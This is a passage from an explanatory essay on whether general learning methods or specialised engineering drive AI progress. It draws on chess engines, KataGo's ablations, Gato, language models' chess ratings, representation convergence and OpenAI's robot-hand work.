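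None of these networks comes close to a full engine. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays the network's first choice without searching. Enlarging the network looks like an inefficient substitute for search. DeepMind's version with 136 million parameters scored 2257, and doubling its size added 42 points, which is within the margin of error.

Using transformers, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one TCEC cup and won two of TCEC's shorter Swiss-system events. According to Chessdom's tables, Stockfish has won all five cups and both Swiss events since then. Transformers made Leela a much stronger rival to Stockfish, but they did not make alpha-beta search obsolete.

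### What knowledge of Go is worth

KataGo allows a more direct estimate of how much task-specific work contributes. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) added both general and Go-specific improvements to AlphaZero's method. Like AlphaZero, KataGo began from random play. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

Some of KataGo's improvements could apply to many games. AlphaZero gets a training target from every move but only one result from each game. KataGo searches quickly on most turns so that it can finish more games, and searches thoroughly on about a quarter of turns to produce good training targets for its moves. It also adds global pooling, which gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board. Researchers had used a similar idea in image classification.

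Other improvements rely on knowledge of Go. KataGo learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and the winning margin. If it misjudges one corner, this gives it feedback about that corner, not just about the loss. It also receives human-designed inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group and whether the opponent can capture the group in a ladder, a long forced sequence that runs diagonally across the board.

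Wu removed these improvements one at a time and trained each version for about two days.

| What Wu removed | Kind | Elo lost with the same training | Training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of quick and thorough searches | General | 87 | 1.37 times as much |
| Extra tries for unusual moves, left out of the training targets | General | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60 times |
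| Prediction of the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Prediction of ownership and score | Go | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go inputs and two small endgame rules | Go | 161 | 1.55 times |

If the effects are independent, the four general improvements multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6. This division is partly a matter of judgement. Wu thinks predicting the parts of a result should help on many tasks, and if predicting ownership and score counts as general, the factors become 5.9 for the general improvements and 1.55 for the Go-specific one. All six together give a factor of about 9, well short of 50. Wu attributes some of the remainder to differences in implementation, and suspects that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs.

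A factor of 2.6 is useful but not decisive. If the price of computing halved every two years, as in the earlier example, a team without any of the Go-specific work would catch up in a little under three years. The chess bias in Leela's network gives a smaller advantage, a saving of about 40%. On this evidence, specialised design in board games provides a temporary lead, much as Sutton described. But developers have kept finding new specialised improvements, so the general method may never overtake the specialised one.

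Measuring only average strength can also miss what a system's specialised parts do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which called KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program, noted that KataGo's changes to AlphaZero's method also protect it from some known weaknesses of other neural Go programs.

### Which parts have converged

| | Stockfish 19 | Leela | KataGo, as Wu described it | EVA-02 |
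|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, quickly updated | Transformer | Convolutional, with global pooling | Transformer |
| Main source of training targets | Leela's evaluations | Leela's own search and game results | Its own search and game results | Another vision network's outputs, then human labels |
| Search | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search | None |
| Input | Pieces, threats, pairs of pawns | Pieces in recent positions, special rules | Stones, recent moves, ladders and other Go features | Patches of pixels |

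The four systems are most alike in how they learn. Each has a neural network trained by gradient methods, which repeatedly make small corrections to its parameters to reduce error, and none relies on a handwritten formula to evaluate its input. In 2016 this was true of the best Go programs and image classifiers but not of the best chess engine. Attention is less widely shared. It is standard in large image classifiers and in Leela, but Stockfish's network is too small and has to run too fast to use it.

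Chess programs are now also trained on one another's evaluations. Stockfish's developers used Leela to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions, and DeepMind trained its searchless network on Stockfish's evaluations. A better evaluation in one program can therefore improve its rivals. This sharing doesn't extend to Go or image classification, where chess evaluations are no use.

Search has not converged, even within one game. Stockfish and Leela play the same chess with very different searches, so the demands of the task can't explain the difference. The hardware and the size of the network explain more of it. In a fixed time,

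positions searched = total operations available / operations per position

Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and examines a huge number of positions with a tiny network, while Leela uses graphics chips and examines far fewer positions with a large network. Each search suits its own network, so a developer who swapped only the search or only the network would probably make the program worse. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* makes a similar point about how chess engines adapt their networks to fast search.

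In image classification, convolution and attention now seem to differ mostly in how much data and compute they need, since both reach similar accuracy with enough of each. For chess and Go programs in competition, efficiency also affects performance, because a program playing on a clock can use any time it saves to search more and play better. In Wu's table, KataGo without the Go inputs is 161 Elo points weaker after equal training or, equivalently, needs 1.55 times as much training to be equally strong.

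This record therefore supports both views in part. The two biggest recent gains in chess, about 90 points from Stockfish's network and over 100 from Leela's transformer, favour the shared-progress view because they came from ideas developed for other tasks, although one of those tasks, shogi, is closely related to chess. Much of Stockfish's other progress fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements. Its developers test more than 10,000 possible changes every year, according to a figure cited by Monroe and colleagues. DeepMind skipped nearly all of that work in 2017 and still beat the 2016 version of Stockfish. Leela takes DeepMind's approach but has lost every TCEC final it has played against Stockfish since 2020, so a team that wants the strongest engine today probably can't skip that work.

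## Whether learning one task helps with another

Leela's chess network and the image classifier EVA-02 are both transformers, but neither can perform the other's task. Programs can have the same design without sharing anything they learned. A single network trained on several tasks shares more than a design across them, but people who cite such networks as evidence of shared progress often treat three separate findings as one.

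Let J_A(D) be a network's score on task A after training on data D, and let D_A and D_B be the training examples for tasks A and B.

- Storage: J_A(D_A + D_B) ≈ J_A(D_A), and the same for B. One network holds both skills at little cost to either.
- Transfer: J_A(D_A + D_B) > J_A(D_A). The examples of B made the network better at A.
- Learning from the prompt: the network performs a new task C after receiving instructions or a few examples as input, with no change to its parameters.

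A large enough network could store the skills for both chess and image classification with no transfer between them. Transfer can also occur when training on one task helps a network learn a second, even if the network then loses its skill at the first. The argument for specialists on a limited budget depends on transfer, because t in that calculation is how much training on one task helps with another.

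### Gato's 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one network could store the skills for unusually different tasks. DeepMind's network, Gato, has about 1.2 billion parameters and uses the same ones to chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato is a transformer that represents all its data as tokens. It splits text into pieces of words and pictures into patches, as a vision transformer does. It represents a button press as a whole number and assigns the force on a robot joint to one of 1,024 bins. The network predicts the next token, as a language model does, and software converts the predictions into words, button presses or arm movements.

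Gato learned its games and robot tasks from examples produced by other programs, copying their actions rather than learning by trial and error. Most of those programs were specialists in one environment. So one network could hold these skills, but other training runs had produced them first.

Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist 100%. The tasks are less varied than that total suggests, since 254 of them take place in one family of 3D mazes. Gato beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Gato may have had too little practice at Atari, which made up about a fifth of its training examples, or too few parameters for so many tasks. Reed and colleagues had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time, and expected a larger version to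 do better. Training on many tasks did less harm on the real robot, where Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a program trained only for stacking.

To measure transfer, the researchers left four tasks out of training. They then fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato on each task, training them further on a limited number of demonstrations. The versions differed in their earlier training.

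| New task | Best earlier training | Effect of earlier training on pictures and text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a simulated cart | All of Gato's data | None |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All of Gato's data, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Other maze tasks were enough | Helpful |
| Atari Boxing | None at all | No benefit |

Tasks from the same family usually helped. Pictures and text helped only in the maze. Reed and colleagues suggest this may be because the maze's images look fairly natural, while Boxing looks like nothing else in the data. In these experiments, t was mostly positive for closely related tasks and near zero or negative for distant ones.

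The gain was much larger when the new task was very similar to one Gato had already learned. Gato's original stacking examples all put a red block on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts with the real arm, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. The simulated demonstrations may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that transfer can save a lot of time-consuming human demonstration.

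Reed and colleagues did not show Gato learning new tasks from its prompt. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration, so they fine-tuned it instead. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) later used Gato's architecture to predict the consequences of actions, so that a planner could choose which action to take. Other roboticists built their policies on general vision-language models, which take both pictures and text.

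### General language models at chess

Companies train language models on text that includes chess games and writing about chess. If a model plays well without special chess training, that is a sign of broad skill, although companies rarely disclose how much chess that text includes.

Chess results from the language models of 2023 and 2024 were very uneven. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a compilation of published ratings, puts gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives, at about 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested other models in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. The chat model GPT-3.5, also from 2023, proposed illegal moves in 75% of the positions it was given, and GPT-4o, from 2024, did so in 41%. Many of these positions were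 deliberately strange, so the results are not directly comparable with the Elo rating. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) also caution in *LLM CHESS* that the favourable early findings often relied on a few models and idealised prompts, such as the record of a game for the model to continue.

Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Before each move, a model could request the board or a list of legal moves. Reasoning models, which companies train to write out long reasoning before they answer, won 45% of their games on average. The other models won 0.7% of theirs, and lost 72% by failing to follow the instructions. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium reasoning setting. At its low setting, it reached only 758 Elo against a chess engine.

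Scores depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers included the board and the legal moves in it, o4-mini's score at its low setting rose from 73% to 97%. A model that fails in the standard set-up may therefore be bad at using the software rather than at choosing moves.

Pleiss and colleagues tested the language models' knowledge of the rules more directly. They used 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 boards with the pieces on random squares. The table gives the share of illegal moves when the models did as little reasoning as possible.

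| Program | Common openings | After random moves | Pieces on random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rules are the same on all these boards, so a program that had fully learned them should not break them more often in strange positions. Some of Claude's errors were only in notation, since 14% of its answers across all three sets were not written as valid moves. The models also chose worse moves in stranger positions, but this is weaker evidence because those positions may be harder. Leela's average loss also varied across the three sets, from 0.04 to 0.54 of a pawn per move.

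More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72% between the minimal and the moderate setting, with each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns. On the random boards, GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of three pawns per move.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, eight language models played a three-day tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won every game and beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800, while other analysts put Grok at 1600 to 1800, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI's o3 Sweeps Grok 4 to Win Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition*.

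Kaggle also ranked the models on more than 40 matches per pairing, with text input and no tools, according to Chessdom. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led this ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation.

The highest recent ratings come from an unofficial leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. It rates Gemini 4 Carbon, a November 2026 model, at 2243, with 99.8% of its moves legal. If errors are independent, the model would still make an illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games. The rating is based on 13 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 on the same leaderboard but 1869 on the one that Doroshenko (2026) covers in *AI Benchmark Digest*. According to the leaderboard *LLM Chess*, Elo ratings from different pools of players are not comparable.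 The best language models are clearly much stronger than those of 2024, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Dedicated chess engines remain far ahead of language models. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3,653, about 1,400 points above Gemini 4 Carbon's rating on chessbenchllm. If the two scales matched, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about three points in 10,000 games against Stockfish. The scales do not match, so this is only a rough indication, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

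### A language model trained on board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV, a DeepMind network with 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of the language model Gemini, only on games. It learned chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the main pieces. Given a position as text, MAV lists moves with the probability of winning after each, and it can also write out the position that follows a move. Stockfish supplied the chess probabilities used in training.

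MAV reached about 2920 Elo without search. With an AlphaZero-style search of 2,000 simulations per move, it reached about 3210, compared with about 3470 for the strongest Stockfish in the test. These ratings overstate MAV's strength, because the scale comes from fast games and MAV is too slow to play them. In chess, the search used MAV's own predictions of legal moves and resulting positions instead of a program containing the rules. Schultz and colleagues also trained a version to write out a small search tree within a single answer, and larger trees made it stronger.

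MAV chose a legal move 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards that never occur in normal play. Pleiss and colleagues used different boards, but the gap between MAV and general models is too large for this to explain much of it. Transformers can learn the rules well enough to handle strange positions, so the general models' illegal moves probably come from their training.

MAV plays four games with one network. Schultz and colleagues did not train a matching network on each game separately, so their results do not show that one game helped with another. Skill may have carried over only partly even between two forms of chess. DeepMind's earlier searchless network, trained only on ordinary chess, was as strong as MAV at ordinary chess but 70 points weaker at Chess960. Schultz and colleagues think this may be because MAV had trained on Chess960.

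MAV also cannot hold a conversation. In October 2026 a Princeton group released Queen, a model that plays chess and explains its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that Queen uses a network from Leela to read the board and a small language model to turn what that network computes into a move and the reasons for it. Leela's network is rated 2987 Elo, Queen 2697, and the language model without Leela's network 514. Nearly all of Queen's chess skill therefore comes from a specialist network, even though users see a single system.

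### General ability or chess data?

Some evidence suggests that language models get better at chess because they get better at reasoning in general. Reasoning models play far better than other language models, and Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between chess scores and scores on a programming benchmark. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called Grok 4's chess a "side effect" and said the company had put little effort into it.

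Other results suggest that chess data matter more. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played better than many newer models, which would be surprising if general ability were enough. In *ChessArena* (2025), a version of the small model Qwen3-8B with extra chess training ranked above the much more general GPT-4.1, but only when it was given a list of legal moves. Without the list, 31% of its moves were illegal. Maia-1100, a small network that imitates human players rated around 1100, ranked above every language model.

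Pleiss and colleagues also compared generations of GPT with little or no reasoning. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in common openings but by only 6% on random boards. One would expect this if newer models had mostly absorbed more chess, or absorbed it better. Reasoning improved play on every kind of board, but by a smaller proportion on random ones.

Both causes probably contribute, and the leaderboards can't separate them. Gemini models hold the top five places among language models on chessbenchllm, which could reflect better reasoning or something specific to Google's training data. Training the same model with and without chess games could settle the question. Until companies publish such a comparison, a higher chess rating is poor evidence of transfer from other subjects.

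### General models as image classifiers

Image classification is a cleaner case because many vision-language models contain a network that is itself a good classifier. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA did significantly worse than CLIP on ImageNet, although they had many more parameters and often used CLIP to process the picture.

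The study traced most of the gap to training data. The models contained the information needed to name the class, but they could not turn it into the right answer without enough examples. They did better on classes that had appeared more often in their training, and with sufficient data they matched the best dedicated classifiers.

The study also found transfer in the other direction. After the researchers added classification examples to one model's training, it improved by 11.8% on a new set of questions about the objects in pictures. This makes sense because answering a question about an object often starts with naming it.

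Errors in ImageNet's labels also made GPT-4o look worse than it was, but it still scored below EVA-02 on the images that Kisel and colleagues relabelled. It remains unclear whether newer general models have caught up.

### Do different networks converge?

Transfer would be easier to explain if networks trained on different data organised the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its output. The paper reports that as vision and language models grow, their representations increasingly place the same inputs close together. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it names after Plato's ideal forms.

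One common measure of this agreement compares nearest neighbours. Researchers take n pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the k closest neighbours of each item within each model. The score is the average overlap:

similarity = (1/n) Σ_i |N_vision(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes two ways to compare models. The first measures how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. If a dog's three nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one model and a wolf, a cat and a cow in the other, the overlap for the dog is 2/3. With 1,000 items and 10 neighbours each, unrelated models would overlap by about 1%. The second method, model stitching, is a stricter test that joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks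 whether the combination still works.

Later studies disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across data types and architectures overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. It also notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the measurements themselves. According to the summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), larger networks leave more room for chance correlations, so some of the reported agreement may be spurious. This can happen with measures that compare the whole table of similarities between inputs. If each representation has far more numbers than there are test inputs, random features can make all inputs about equally dissimilar, so two unrelated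 networks can produce nearly the same table.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using a measure of this type called CKA, on which 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. Networks with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so much of the similarity seems to come from their common architecture. The trained models were most similar in how they processed the input, and more similar on hard problems they got wrong than on easy ones. The study describes its results as narrowing the hypothesis, not refuting it. A high score for untrained transformers does not explain why a vision model and a language model would become more similar as they grow.

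The hypothesis has had little testing in games and robotics. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* notes that researchers have studied it mainly in pictures and text, and much less in networks that predict the results of actions. Even strong convergence would not guarantee transfer. The vision-language models of 2024 already contained the information needed to classify a picture, but they still required many examples to use it.

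## Why dexterous manipulation came later

Robot hands are the hardest case for the view that cheaper computing and general learning methods drive progress on every task. Computers have long outplayed people at chess and Go, but the best policy trained on all 50 of HandsOn's core tasks still fails in about seven of ten attempts. Supporters of the view have to explain why manipulation is so far behind.

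### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. He argued that animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, and people have inherited so much skill that both seem easy. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard because people have not yet mastered it.

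A skill's age can't be the whole explanation, as Erdil argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He also argues that genes can't store a grasping skill connection by connection, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the human genome has only 3 billion base pairs, less than a gigabyte. Genes can specify only the brain's layout, some basic instincts and the way it learns. On this account, a child learns to use its hands with an excellent inherited learning algorithm, and AI needs far more data to make up for a worse one.

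Erdil also suggests that the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average. Almost everyone can button a shirt, while a grandmaster is vastly better at chess than a casual player, so chess looks harder. If he is right, AI should tend to master the tasks with the largest gaps first. He calls this account speculative. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* takes the paradox as a sign that human ability is specialised.

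The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the claim. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is 0. But if researchers look only at the 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, they will find a correlation of −1.

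Narayanan's best counterexample to Moravec's paradox is vision. Object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning on graphics chips greatly improved it around 2012. The main scientific ideas predated Moravec's book. Once there was enough computing power, a general method worked on a skill that evolved very long ago, and on the shared-progress view the same should happen with manipulation. The precedent is imperfect because people had already taken huge numbers of photographs for other reasons, while nobody had a similar stock of recorded hand movements and forces.

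### What a robot hand has to cope with

A finger holds an object by friction. The object stays in place as long as

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force

where μ depends on the two surfaces. Suppose two fingers hold an object that weighs 3 newtons, about 300 grams, and μ is 0.5. Each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the surface is a little greasy and μ is 30% lower, each has to press with 4.3 newtons, and a hand that presses with 3.5 will drop the object. Pressing as hard as possible isn't a solution, because it would crush an egg. Contact forces also change abruptly. A fingertip one millimetre above a surface exerts no force on it, so a tiny error in position can change what happens next.

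A camera image doesn't show an object's weight or friction, and the robot's fingers hide the parts of the object they touch. The program has to work out what the camera can't show from how the object responds when the hand moves it.

Learning by trial and error on a real robot hand is also slow. One hand produces one hour of experience per hour, it wears out, and someone has to pick up whatever it drops. A simulator is much faster, but a program can learn to rely on the simulator's errors and then fail on the real robot, a problem researchers call the reality gap.

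Finally, robot hands are not good enough. According to Brooks, the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. He says no one has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Cheaper chips help with simulation but do not make a robot's tendons more durable.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tried to overcome most of these obstacles with computing power. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a program to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand to a target orientation, then to a new target each time it succeeded. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one target, or reached 50 targets.

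The researchers trained the program with PPO, using the same code that had trained OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. They didn't modify the code and report that it needed little tuning. The reward at each step was

r_t = d_t − d_(t+1)

where d_t is the angle between the block's orientation and the target before the step, and d_(t+1) is the angle after it. A movement that brought the block from 0.9 to 0.8 radians from its target earned 0.1. Reaching the target earned another 5, and dropping the block cost 20. The reward says nothing about how to hold a block, but the program discovered several grasps that people use.

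All the training took place in a simulator, which generated in an hour the experience a single real hand would have needed about two years to gather. The simulator was only a rough approximation. For example, it treated the fingertips as rigid and turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons. The researchers therefore used domain randomisation, which means training on many slightly different versions of the simulated world. They varied friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%, and added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. A program that can handle all these versions has a better chance of handling the real world.

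They then left out parts of the randomisation and tested each resulting program ten times on the real hand.

| Simulated training | Median number of targets reached |
|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in friction, mass and other physical properties | 2 |
| No delays, random pushes or similar effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

Randomisation increased the simulated experience the program needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100. The program also needed memory to do well on the real hand, where networks that could remember earlier moments reached a median of 13 targets and those without memory reached 3 or 3.5. After five seconds with a simulated block, the researchers could usually tell from the network's memory whether the block was larger than average, so the program was evidently picking up some properties it couldn't observe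 directly.

The gap between simulation and the real hand remained large. The median trial in simulation reached 50 targets, the maximum, while the ten real trials with full randomisation ranged from 1 to 50. On the real hand, the median fell to 5 with an eight-sided prism, after extra training, and the researchers never got more than a few rotations in a row with a ball. Locking one wrist joint raised the median for the block to 28.5, though the researchers ran those trials at a different time. The robot broke often, and each repair could change how it behaved.

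This is strong evidence for a shared method, since one unmodified learning program worked for both a video game and a physical hand. (DreamerV3's robot tasks were all simulated.) But the method would have failed on the real hand without the simulator work. Some of that work is reusable, since randomisation designed for the block also helped with the prism. *Isaac Gym (2021)* later reproduced the block task in a simulator that runs on graphics chips, so robot training can now use the same kind of hardware as language model training.

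### The Rubik's Cube

A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) applied the same training system to a harder problem. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the trained program only had to carry out the turns with one hand, without dropping the cube.

The main new technique was automatic domain randomisation. The researchers started with a single simulated world and let the computer widen the ranges for friction, size and other properties as the program improved, instead of choosing those ranges by hand. They first tested this on the old block task.

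| Training | Average targets reached in simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and with more computers | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, the longest and most varied training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training, the program with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation but much worse in reality, so a simulator score can be a poor guide to skill with a real hand. The table also shows real performance rising steadily as simulated experience increases and becomes more varied, as one would expect on the shared-progress view. However, each real-world average comes from only ten trials.

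The researchers also reran the 2018 program on the 2019 robot, and its median fell from 13 targets to 2, presumably because they had since changed the hand and the simulator. Replacing the physical board would not affect how well a chess program plays.

For the cube, the researchers used a fixed sequence of 43 actions, 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best program completed at least half of the sequence in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2. Two full completions in 10 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the program had to rely on cameras for the angles, it completed half the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and never finished it. For the camera trials, the researchers also had to cut a corner out of each centre sticker, because an ordinary sticker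 looks the same after a quarter turn.

Training took several months and used 64 graphics chips and 920 other machines with 32 processor cores each. It generated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with 40,000 for OpenAI Five. Meanwhile, the researchers kept changing the simulation, the network and the hyperparameters. They also rebuilt the sensor cube's electronics, put more rubber on the fingertips, strengthened the tendons and manually set the motors' force limits. The result therefore combined a very general learning algorithm with a lot of engineering specific to that hand and cube.

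Akkaya and colleagues found that the program adapted while it worked. In simulation, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When they disabled a joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

### Turning a vision-language model into a robot controller

OpenAI's hand programs each learned one task. Many roboticists now start with a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text, and train it to output movements as well. They call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains (2026)* traces the approach through several systems. RT-1 was a transformer trained on data from real robots. Its successor, RT-2, was a vision-language model further trained on robot recordings, and it represented movements as tokens, much as Gato had. The Open X-Embodiment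 project then pooled data from different kinds of robot.

In a system like RT-2, the process works roughly as follows:

1. Developers take a model that can already connect the words "red mug" with a region of a picture.
2. They convert recorded robot movements into tokens. If a joint command runs from −1 to 1 and they divide this range into 256 bins, a command of 0.3 falls into bin 166, counting from 0.
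3. They continue training on both web data and robot recordings.
4. On the robot, the model receives a camera image and an instruction, and software converts the tokens it predicts into a movement. The model then receives a new image, and the cycle repeats.

Bins force the model to round its commands. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, avoids this with flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a movement. During training, the developers mix a recorded movement A with random noise ε:

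x = (1 − s) × ε + s × A

Here s runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the recorded movement. The network takes x, s, the image and the instruction as input and learns to predict the direction A − ε. If the correct command is 0.3 and the noise is −0.5, the direction is 0.8. A trained network can then start at −0.5 and reach 0.3 in ten steps of 0.08.

Pretraining on the web can teach a robot what a mug looks like and what people mean by "put it on the shelf". It is less likely to teach how hard to grip the mug, since pictures and captions don't record force. Results from earlier systems fit this. Pretraining on pictures and text alone made Gato worse at assembly with a simulated robot arm, and GPT-6 rarely succeeded on HandsOn without training on the demonstrations. Neither result isolates what web data add to a modern VLA. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on the same demonstrations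 twice, once starting from web-trained parameters and once from random ones, and compare the two on unfamiliar objects and on familiar objects that need careful force. Web data should help more with the unfamiliar objects.

VLAs also give little warning of failure. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* notes that the robot's other software may have no information about which outcomes the model considered, its level of confidence, or whether it has a way to recover.

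Success rates from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on who chose the tasks. ROBOTERA's press release reported much higher rates on three tasks than HandsOn found across 50. Physical Intelligence claims "open-world generalization" for π0.5, the successor to π0, but checking that claim requires places and objects that the developers did not pick. Researchers have begun to build such tests. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* cites RoboArena, which distributes real-world evaluations of general robot policies, AutoEval, which automates them, and LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark designed to detect whether a policy has just memorised its tasks. Until more results come from tests like these, company demonstrations are weak evidence of general dexterity.

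### Too little data, or the wrong method?

Companies that build humanoid robots mostly expect them to learn dexterity from data. Figure plans to train its robots on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks, reasoning that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does. Tesla used to collect data with motion-capture suits and remote control, but now has workers wear five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. Brooks reconstructs the companies' reasoning this way: learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, so it should work for dexterity too.

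Data for dexterous manipulation is scarce. The demonstrations for HandsOn last about 56 hours in total. OpenAI's block program needed 100 years of simulated experience, almost 16,000 times as much, to learn one task. The comparison is rough, because a demonstration shows a good way to do the task, while trial and error includes many bad ones.

Brooks argues that more of the same data will not be enough, because most of these recordings leave out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

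The match experiment is good evidence that touch helps, but she did light the match in the end. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice. OpenAI's hand also turned blocks without using touch sensing at the fingertips. It had pressure sensors, but Andrychowicz and colleagues did not use them because their readings also varied with temperature and air pressure, which made them hard to simulate. Touch is therefore not necessary for every kind of dexterity, though it may be necessary for reliable work with small, soft or hidden objects.

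Speech recognition could borrow from telephone engineering, but Brooks points out that nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. He mentions one promising attempt, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its own touch sensors detect.

Brooks also objects to what robots learn, which is typically a policy that chooses each action from the current sensor readings. He suspects that people follow a plan made of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. This idea is more speculative than his argument about touch, and OpenAI's results count somewhat against it, since ordinary reinforcement learning produced programs that kept a memory of earlier events and adapted to them.

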